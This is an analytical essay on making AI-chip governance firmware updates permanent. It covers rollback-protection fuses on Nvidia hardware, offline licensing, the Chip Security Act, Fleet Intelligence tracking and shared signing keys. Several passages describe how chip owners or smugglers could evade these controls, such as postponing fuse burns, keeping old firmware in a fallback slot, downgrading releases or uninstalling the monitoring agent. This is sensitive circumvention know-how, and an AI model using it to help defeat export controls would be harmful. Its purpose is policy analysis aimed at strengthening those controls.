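Nvidia burns the first part of each floor into the chip on its production line as an ordinary binary number, which works because the factory writes it only once. The second part is a thermometer counter that can rise after the chip is sold. The first boot program has seven factory bits, which can hold a value up to 127, and 32 field fuses, so its floor can reach 159. The video decoder's firmware has only two factory bits and 16 field fuses, so its floor can reach only 19.

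If a chip leaves the factory with a value of 3 and two field fuses burn later, its floor becomes 5. A newer chip with a factory value of 5 has the same floor before any of its field fuses burn.

The current documentation keeps this division. Nvidia states that its own ratchet fuses "cannot be programmed from software", and that it may raise their level if someone finds a serious enough security hole. For chips that customers already have, the factory value is therefore final, and only the field fuses can raise the minimum firmware version.

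Before those fuses can be burned, the device maker, such as a car company, has to burn an opt-in fuse. The normal boot software checks for this and doesn't raise the floor unless the device maker has opted in. But Nvidia notes that only software enforces this check, so whoever signs the boot software could presumably release a version that ignores the opt-in fuse.

Even after a chip is opted in to rollback protection, it may run new firmware for a long time without raising its floor. The boot software first checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature, because the fuse burn that raises the floor could fail under bad conditions. If a reading is unsuitable, the chip continues booting and tries again at the next boot. This makes sense in a car, which needs to start even in cold weather. On an AI accelerator, it could let an owner who controls the power supply and cooling postpone the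 burn indefinitely.

The owner can also delay raising the floor by leaving the second copy of the boot software on an old release, because the chip raises the floor only to the lower of the versions in its two slots. If slot A holds release 2 and slot B still holds release 1, the floor stays at 1. This keeps the fallback copy usable. Android makes the same trade-off for phones whose users switch between two systems.

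On a chip in its secured state, Nvidia's boot software blocks further fuse burning before it starts the operating system. An attacker who takes over the operating system therefore can't raise the minimum firmware version above every existing release and leave the car unable to start.

The device reports the result to its operating system as one of six statuses, including "updated", "failed" and "no_option". The last means the maker never burned the opt-in fuse. These statuses would be useful to an honest engineer, but an owner who controls the operating system could change what an inspector sees. A signed attestation report that included the same status would be much harder to fake.

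### Where the ratchet is weaker

On DRIVE, the permanent start-up code checks the version of the first boot program, and that program also checks its own version. In the older release, the programs on the chip's small controllers, which handle tasks such as security and video decoding, only checked themselves, and Nvidia marked a check by permanent start-up code as still to be decided. A program that checks itself can block a downgrade only if the old version contains the check, which is also a limitation on the Nintendo Switch.

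Customers' own software gets less direct protection. According to Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, the Jetson Orin doesn't have enough fuses for every later program, and customers may add or replace programs. A signed configuration file therefore lists each program's minimum version, and only that file has a counter in fuses, with 128 steps.

Nvidia demonstrates this by installing version 3 of the UEFI start-up firmware and then version 1. The device stops with an error because the file still requires version 3. However, the demonstration does not replace the file. If the fuse counter has not risen, someone could install an older signed file with the older firmware, and both would pass.

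By default, the file's counter won't have risen, since the Jetson raises it only if its opt-in fuse is also set. Nvidia strongly recommends enabling secure boot as well, which is a separate step. A buyer who reads only that the Jetson "supports rollback protection" could easily miss that the fuse-based part is off by default.

### What this could mean for GPUs already sold

There is no public information on whether the H100 or any other data-centre GPU divides its floor in this way. The answer matters a great deal for a governance update on chips already in use, so both possibilities are considered below.

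If these GPUs had only factory fuses, a chip's floor could never rise after sale. An H100 that left the factory with a floor of 1 could always go back to release 1, and Petrie's proposal that existing owners raise the floor when they install the new firmware would be impossible. Nvidia could still easily protect new chips by setting their floor to 2 at the factory.

If the chips also had fuses that could be blown in the field, as on DRIVE, the update could become permanent on those already sold. The owner might still have to opt in, provide the right voltages and update both firmware slots. An owner who objects to the rule would have little reason to do any of that, unless Nvidia released firmware that would not run until the minimum allowed version had been raised.

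The GPUs may not follow the DRIVE design closely. In a car, the device maker signs some of the software and wants some control over when old versions stop working. A company that buys an H100 has no comparable role in its firmware, so an opt-in fuse would be less useful. The CEC could also store a minimum version in its own memory and follow different rules for raising it. On the other hand, the same company designs both product lines, and a factory-set minimum is an easy way to keep old firmware off new chips. The DRIVE pages show that "rollback protection" can mean a minimum version that customers decide when to raise, but they don't establish that it means this on the H100.

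Nvidia's downgrade limit for confidential computing on Hopper servers, described in the previous section, doesn't settle the question either, because a fuse, a failed attestation or a support policy could each explain it.

### A minimum set by the driver

Nvidia has also imposed a minimum firmware version from outside the GPU, through the driver that the server's operating system uses to operate it. According to Nvidia's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026), the driver released on 28 April 2026 fails to start on certain Hopper GPUs if their firmware is older than version 96.00.68.00. Without a working driver, the GPU can't do useful work.

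The rule applies to Hopper GPUs with a particular hardware subrevision. Nvidia lists it among the driver's known issues and tells customers to update the firmware first, which suggests a compatibility problem rather than a security measure. A designer could deliberately use the same method to make new drivers reject any firmware without location verification.

Making new drivers require new firmware has one advantage over setting a minimum firmware version in fuses. It puts pressure on owners who have never installed the new firmware, because they can't use the new drivers without it, and new AI software tends to need newer drivers over time.

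But the pressure is weak in the short run, because the firmware still starts and the owner can keep using an older driver. The H100 NVL works with driver branches from R535 onwards, and the April 2026 driver belongs to branch R595, so the owner has several years of older drivers to choose from. For someone running a fixed set of training software on smuggled chips, an old driver may be good enough for the rest of the chips' useful life. Nvidia also publishes source code for part of its driver, so a capable owner might be able to remove the check, depending on where it is.

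### Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia's DGX B200 server uses Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. Its *Security* page describes Secure Flash, which blocks unsigned or unverified firmware, and explains how Nvidia encrypts the firmware, but it doesn't mention rollback. As described, neither feature would stop a downgrade, because an old release has a genuine signature and a saved copy is already encrypted correctly.

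The switch trays of the GB200, a rack in which separate switches connect 72 Blackwell GPUs, provide better evidence. Nvidia's (2025) release notes for the trays' management controller list new support for setting the minimum security version of all components to 1. That controller software shipped with the rack's first general release, according to Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Previous Releases*. Nvidia can evidently raise the minimum security version on at least some data-centre equipment without setting it at the factory.

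Nvidia's manual for the same controller also shows an action called "SetIrreversibleConfig" on one of the tray's security chips, with the corresponding setting switched off in the example. The name suggests that an administrator has to allow permanent changes before the chip will make them. If so, the operator decides whether to allow them, much as the device maker does on DRIVE. All of this evidence concerns the switch trays, though, and the GPUs sit in other trays with their own security chips.

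The GPUs' firmware can be rolled back in at least one case. In release notes for the GB200, Nvidia (2026) lists a supported path in both directions between software releases 1.3.2 and 1.3.6, which contain different GPU firmware. The GPUs could still have a floor that blocks much older releases, because these two may share an SVN above it. Release 1.3.6 fixed ordinary faults, including a crash after about 67 days of continuous running, and a sensible designer would not raise the SVN for those.

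Nvidia itself rolled back the CPU-side start-up firmware on the GB300, a later Blackwell rack, to deal with processor cores locking up (Nvidia, 2026). The release notes give the older version as 02.05.05 in one place and 2.05.06 in another. It didn't support memory from two manufacturers, so systems with that memory would not start without a patch. A regulator who wanted every component's minimum version to rise with every release would have to allow for cases like this, either by permitting a downgrade or by requiring Nvidia to sign the old code again.

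Nvidia does not appear to have published the rollback counter size for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, or a policy for raising its minimum allowed firmware version. A buyer therefore can't assume that Rubin works like either the GB200's switch trays or the H100.

### Other makers' accelerators

Public information about version floors seems even scarcer for AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and none of it appears to be as detailed as Nvidia's documentation for DRIVE. These chips may well have floors, because makers often leave security features out of public documents. A regulator would have to ask the makers directly and preferably test their answers on real hardware.

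AMD's record on server processors is weak evidence about its Instinct accelerators, which could be better or worse protected. Its version-bound attestation keys and its command for making an update permanent belong to the EPYC server line, and even there the protection varied between generations.

AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia all contribute to Caliptra, the open security block whose counters the second section describes. If an accelerator used it as specified, outsiders would know far more about its floor than they do about the H100's:

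| | How far the floor can rise | Can it rise after sale? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | Not stated in the brief | Not stated in the brief | Attestation exists, but Nvidia doesn't state whether it covers the floor |
| DRIVE, first boot program | 32 steps above the factory value | Yes, after the device maker opts in | A status in the operating system |
| Jetson Orin, configuration file | 128 steps | Yes, after someone burns the opt-in fuse | The state of the opt-in fuse, on the device itself |
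| GB200 switch tray | At least to 1 | Apparently yes | Not clear |
| Caliptra design | At least 64 steps | Yes, when signed firmware calls for it | The floor, in the attestation report |

However, a company can contribute to Caliptra's design without using it in its products. Buyers would need the maker to name the chips that contain Caliptra and confirm that version checking stays enabled in production units.

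Google designs its TPUs and has run most of them in its own data centres, so it is usually the owner and presumably also controls the signing key. A floor would protect Google from an intruder who wanted to restore old firmware, but it would not force Google to follow a rule it disliked, because a floor doesn't restrain whoever signs the firmware. The situation changes when a TPU goes to another company's data centre, because Google and the owner then have separate interests, as Nvidia and its customers do.

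The United States can press Nvidia or AMD to add location verification and raise the minimum firmware version their chips accept, but it has no such leverage over Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips. Smuggling rules also have little to do with chips that China makes for itself. Strong rollback protection on an Ascend chip would preserve whatever firmware Huawei had signed, and the Chinese government would be better placed than any other to decide what that firmware contained.

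## Making a governance update permanent on new and sold chips

Before a chip leaves the factory, its designer can load new firmware and raise the minimum firmware version the chip will accept. After that, someone has to persuade or compel the customer to do both. Petrie's design for offline licensing covers both new and sold chips. A chip stops computing unless its owner keeps supplying licences signed by a regulator. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can email a list of chip identification numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

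### How licensing depends on the floor

Each licence is a small signed file that contains a chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 GHz would use up in just under eight days.

After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence and checks that:

1. the identification number belongs to this chip
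2. the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before
3. the allowance is reasonable, for instance not negative
4. the regulator's signature is valid.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number as used and starts counting down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, because it does not compute without a valid one.

All four checks and the regulator's public key are in replaceable firmware. If release 2 introduces licensing, an owner who can go back to release 1 needs no licence. Petrie would therefore have the factory install release 2 on new chips and raise their floor before sale. Owners of older chips would install release 2 themselves, raise the floor, and prove it with an attestation report that includes the floor.

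Petrie rates that report as medium importance, below rollback protection itself. This seems right for new chips, because the factory has already set the floor. The report matters more on a sold chip, because whoever has to raise the floor may want to keep it low.

### Spare fuses for spent licences

An owner could try to reuse a licence. Recording used licences in ordinary flash can't prevent this, because the owner can restore an earlier copy. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses instead, with the same kind of counter that stores the minimum firmware version. The scheme already fails if someone defeats that kind of counter, so relying on it for licences too adds little risk.

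The chip then burns at least one fuse per licence, and Petrie guessed that only tens or hundreds of fuses are available. The table assumes a three-year useful life and no restarts.

| Spare fuses | Shortest licence that lasts three years, one fuse each | With three fuses for each licence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36.5 days | 110 days |
| 100 | 11 days | 33 days |
| 300 | 3.7 days | 11 days |

Petrie's eight-day example would need about 142 licences over three years, so it would not fit in 100 fuses.

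Restarts make the shortage worse. In this design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence and needs a new one. Each chip in a server that restarts once a week would use at least 156 licences in three years, however long each licence lasts. A chip with 100 fuses would run out in less than two years and could never accept another licence, even if its owner was honest.

Longer licences use fewer fuses but weaken enforcement. Moving a chip cuts its power, so a smuggler would lose the licence in use but could then run the chip for more than three months on a stored 110-day licence. Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To address this, Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more.

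A chip with no suitable memory could instead generate a random number at each start and ask the regulator to sign it, so it wouldn't need a record of past licences. This would remove the fuse limit, but every restart would depend on a prompt reply from the regulator.

### One flawed release

Suppose releases 2 to 4 contain a bug that lets owners skip the licence check. Release 5 fixes it and raises the floor to 3. What an owner can do depends on when the chip last received an update:

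| Chip | Floor | Can it start release 1? | Can it start a flawed release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold before the rule and never updated | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Last updated to release 4 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Updated to release 5, or made later | 3 | No | No |

Petrie warns that chips last updated before a flawed release can use that release indefinitely. The chips in the middle row are especially disappointing for a regulator because their owners installed the licensing firmware. The regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the chip proves that its floor is 3, but an owner who can skip the licence check doesn't need a renewal.

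An owner in the first row already has release 1, which needs no licence, but might still want a flawed release because the chip could then report that it runs licensing firmware while the owner ignores the licences. A regulator that accepted release 2 or any later release would count that chip as compliant.

Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release and a bounty for researchers who report flaws privately. The first licensing release probably needs the most testing, because some owners will install it to satisfy the rule and never update again.

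### Later designs and firmware

Petrie intended firmware licensing as a first stage. New chips with sturdier hardware would follow two to four years later. The licence format would stay the same, so the regulator could keep its approval process.

Later proposals rely less on the accelerator's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees add a separate processor that checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They consider ways to implement this ranging from firmware changes to custom circuits. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, each using random numbers so that old licences can't be replayed. An owner couldn't remove these circuits by installing old firmware, but new firmware couldn't fix a design mistake in them either.

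*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features built into chips as one of six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement. The others rely on monitoring devices attached to the chips or on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several of these don't depend on the accelerator's firmware, so they might also cover chips that countries already have.

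### Pressure on owners of sold chips

An update can be made permanent on a sold chip only if the minimum firmware version the chip accepts can still be raised, which would be impossible if the fuses that set it could be blown only at the factory. The owner also has to cooperate. A law could compel owners within a government's reach to update. For owners beyond that reach, Petrie proposes making the update a condition of keeping the warranty or of favourable treatment for future export licences. Drivers that require new firmware and licences that expire would also give owners reasons to update.

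| Lever | Effect on an ordinary cloud company | Effect on a smuggler who already has the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Future purchases | Strong if the company needs newer chips to compete | None directly, since the smuggler buys under other names |
| Warranty | Moderate, because repairs and replacements are expensive | None, since a claim would reveal the chip |
| Driver support | Weak at first, stronger as new software needs newer drivers | Weak if old drivers run the software the smuggler needs |
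| Expiring licences | Strong if the chip already enforces them | Strong on the same condition, otherwise none |

If 5% of chips fail each year and a replacement costs $30,000, a warranty is worth about $1,500 per chip per year to an operator, or $15 million per year for a fleet of 10,000. A company might accept location verification to keep its warranty, but a smuggler has already given up warranty coverage and can keep some spare chips instead.

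A chip designer can still hurt companies that supply smugglers by refusing to sell them more chips. Suppose an intermediary in a permitted country orders 2,000 GPUs, sends them to China and then tries to order another 2,000. If the first batch never reports its location, the designer can refuse the second order. The smuggled chips keep working, but the intermediary needs a new identity to buy more. This works only if someone checks for location reports before the next sale, and it has no effect on a supplier who planned only one large order.

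Only the last measure can stop a chip from working once a smuggler has it, and only if the chip left the factory with licensing installed and older firmware releases blocked. For chips sold without licensing, inspections and criminal investigations may be more useful than any update.

Petrie also suggests that governments could reward adoption by letting designers sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. This might persuade a designer to build the feature and new buyers to accept it, but it offers little to someone who has already obtained chips illegally.

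### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June 2026, proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. It would require covered AI data-centre products to have a "chip security mechanism" when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo.

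Firmware is one permitted way to meet the requirement. The text specifically includes location checks that measure the delay to trusted servers and use secure software or firmware. It also allows on-site audits, or regular confirmation from a trusted company that it still controls every chip. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the requirement without changing any firmware.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator that knows the date can move or replace chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal experience and was criticising an earlier version of the Act, but the June text has the same wording. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections, during which inspectors could also look for signs of tampering.

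The text limits how anyone may read it. Nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to:

- require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting a chip to an approved area)
- require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware
- apply its requirements to chips in the United States.

These are limits on what the section orders, not outright bans, and the text leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. But a Secretary who wanted to require Petrie's licensing scheme would probably need to use those other powers, because a chip that halts without a licence has a kill switch. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster originally planned a bill with rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The June text keeps only the tracking rules.

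Location verification would therefore have to rely on the rollback counters in current chips, unless designers voluntarily improve them. The requirement also refers to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which again favours existing features. Raising the minimum firmware version shouldn't count as hindering a chip's functions, since the chip still works with current firmware. The more natural reading of the limit on hardware changes is that it concerns redesigned or added parts, though someone could argue that burning a fuse is also a physical change to hardware. Commerce could settle the point in its regulations.

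Another provision could help a regulator find out what those counters can do. Under it, Commerce may require a chip's designer to supply essential information about the chip's security mechanism for a government record of exported chips. That information might include the counter details that Nvidia left out of its H100 brief.

The main requirement mostly doesn't cover chips already in use. A GPU already running in a Malaysian data centre needs no new mechanism while it stays there with the same owner, but a sale to another Malaysian company could bring it under the requirement. Commerce could still check and record the location and ownership of previously exported chips, but the text doesn't require their owners to install new firmware.

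The timetable is slow compared with an accelerator's three-year useful life:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days after the law takes effect |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days |
| First requirement and final rule | One year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years |
| Possible requirement for those mechanisms | Up to two years after the assessment |

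Chips sold on the day the law took effect could be near the end of their useful life before Commerce required anything stronger. The final rule may also require companies to report chips that fail verification, including those with evidence of tampering. Reinstalling old firmware to remove a location check would presumably be reportable if someone detected it.

The House approved its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Negotiations over the Chip Security Act were still under way in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the final package. Congress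 had not settled the matter by then, so the June wording could still be changed or removed.

### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

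When Nvidia first described the service, it was opt-in and customers installed it themselves. By early November 2026, Nvidia required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, said his company would install the tool if doing so helped customers get approval for GPUs. New US rules had just made export licences mandatory for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

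Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, an ordinary program on the server that collects GPU data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent is open source, and Nvidia describes it as read-only, meaning it doesn't change the server's configuration. It gathers signed measurements from supported GPUs, and Nvidia's attestation service compares them with the expected values every day or on demand. Nvidia doesn't mention a version floor in this description, and a read-only program couldn't raise one.

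A server's administrator can also remove the agent with the single uninstall command in Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. Nvidia hasn't described anything in the GPU that would stop it from working without the agent, so for now the requirement seems to rest on contracts and the threat of losing supply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, named the GPU generations covered or explained what happens to operators who refuse.

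Removal could still leave evidence. If 500 enrolled GPUs stopped reporting, Nvidia could ask the operator for an explanation and inspect the site. But a smuggler who never enrols a chip would leave no such evidence. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while the first section's estimate of smuggled chips is more than four times as large.

Unlike a firmware rule, ordinary software can reach older chips quickly. Nvidia's *Release Notes* record added support for the A100, from the generation before Hopper, and for the L40 and L40S data-centre GPUs. However, the service's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so on an H100 the agent can report the data the server gives it but can't supply a signed measurement from the GPU.

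A chip's location is uncertain even when its reports are genuine. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks based on signal delay are accurate to about 20 miles at best. These checks also can't identify who is renting a GPU remotely.

Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that the Nvidia CEO told senators on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect smuggling but added that "no company alone" could stop it. Fleet Intelligence is a useful detection tool for willing customers. To make it hard to remove, Nvidia would have to tie the GPU's operation to it, which would come close to the kill switch that the June text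 avoids.

### Who may raise the floor

A floor protects any update the signing authority puts above it, including a harmful one. Suppose a government secretly orders a designer to add remote surveillance to release 7 and raise the floor to 4. An owner who discovered the surveillance could return to release 6 if the chip had no rollback protection. Otherwise, the owner would have to keep release 7, switch the chip off, or hope that the designer signs a release without the surveillance.

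Someone who stole the signing key could do similar damage by forging a release with the highest possible SVN, which would use up the counter and block every existing genuine release.

Offline licensing divides power between a regulator and a designer only while the designer cooperates or the law compels it to. Petrie wants the regulator to decide who gets licences, because a company might avoid refusing customers for fear of harming its reputation. The company would only distribute the signed files. But the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the designer could replace that key in the next release or leave out the licence check.

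Opponents of chip controls have raised related concerns:

- **Industry.** According to the CAIS Action Fund, a US group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, technology and semiconductor trade associations argue that location verification is untested and needs years of further review. They want validation "at a global deployment scale" first. Rudometkin worries about delays for honest customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks.
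- **The Chinese government.** Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports its objection to adding three export-control measures to the defence bill. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.
- **Security specialists.** A central means of disabling chips would be a valuable target for hackers. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument against kill switches in August 2025.

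The CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia has called software-based location verification technically feasible, and that prototypes already run on the H100. It adds that nobody can validate a system at global scale without first deploying it. These points answer the claim that the technology doesn't work, but they are less convincing about permanence, because a prototype doesn't show that owners can't remove the check or that a mistaken fuse burn will be harmless. A designer could address both sides' concerns by deploying the location check widely first and raising the minimum firmware version only after a trial.

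The Chinese objection also has some substance. A Chinese company that legally buys an American chip has little protection against a hostile update if the floor prevents it from returning to earlier firmware. The floor could stop an owner from removing a backdoor, even though it doesn't create one. The security objection applies most strongly to remote shutdown. A location check that can't halt the chip gives a hacker less to exploit, although the key that signs its firmware could still be misused.

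### Sharing control of updates

Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, or a fraction such as two-thirds of an approved group. The same idea could apply to firmware and to raising the floor. If an action needs *k* signatures from *n* organisations, a thief has to obtain *k* keys, while the number of organisations that can block it by refusing is

**n − k + 1.**

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge approval | Refusals needed to block it |
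|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. Under the two-of-three rule, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 0.03%. In practice the risk would be higher, because the organisations might share software or answer to the same government. Requiring all three signatures protects better against theft, but then any one organisation can hold up an urgent security fix.

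Sold chips are a problem here too, because their permanent start-up code may expect one signature from one key. The designer could split its private key into shares, and the holders could jointly produce an ordinary signature that these chips would accept, without anyone reassembling the key. But the designer would have to destroy every complete copy of the key, and outsiders would have no sure way to confirm that it had.

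A public log would make secret updates harder. Before releasing a firmware image, the designer would publish its hash, SVN and intended floor in a log that outsiders can check for deleted or altered entries. Owners could refuse any update missing from the log. This would help a customer singled out by a government for a special version. It wouldn't help against an order that applied openly to everyone, and an old chip wouldn't check the log by itself.

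A log also can't show what the code does. Petrie recommends outside auditors and attack testing by researchers independent of the chip makers, because the makers have an interest in keeping costs and disruption low. Petrie would also have the makers pay the bug bounties, if the law allows it, to give them a reason to get the design right. Reviewers looking for a hidden function would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the exact image the designer plans to sign.

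It would be sensible to require more approval for raising a floor than for publishing an update. The designer could release an urgent fix under its own signature and leave the floor alone, so owners could still return to the earlier version if the fix was faulty or hostile. Raising the floor would then require an outside review and a second organisation's signature. Owners who didn't want the update could exploit the old flaw during the review, so the review would need a deadline, perhaps the 30 days suggested earlier for the trial. New chips could use permanent start-up code to require the second signature. On chips already sold, customers would have to trust the designer to follow the procedure.
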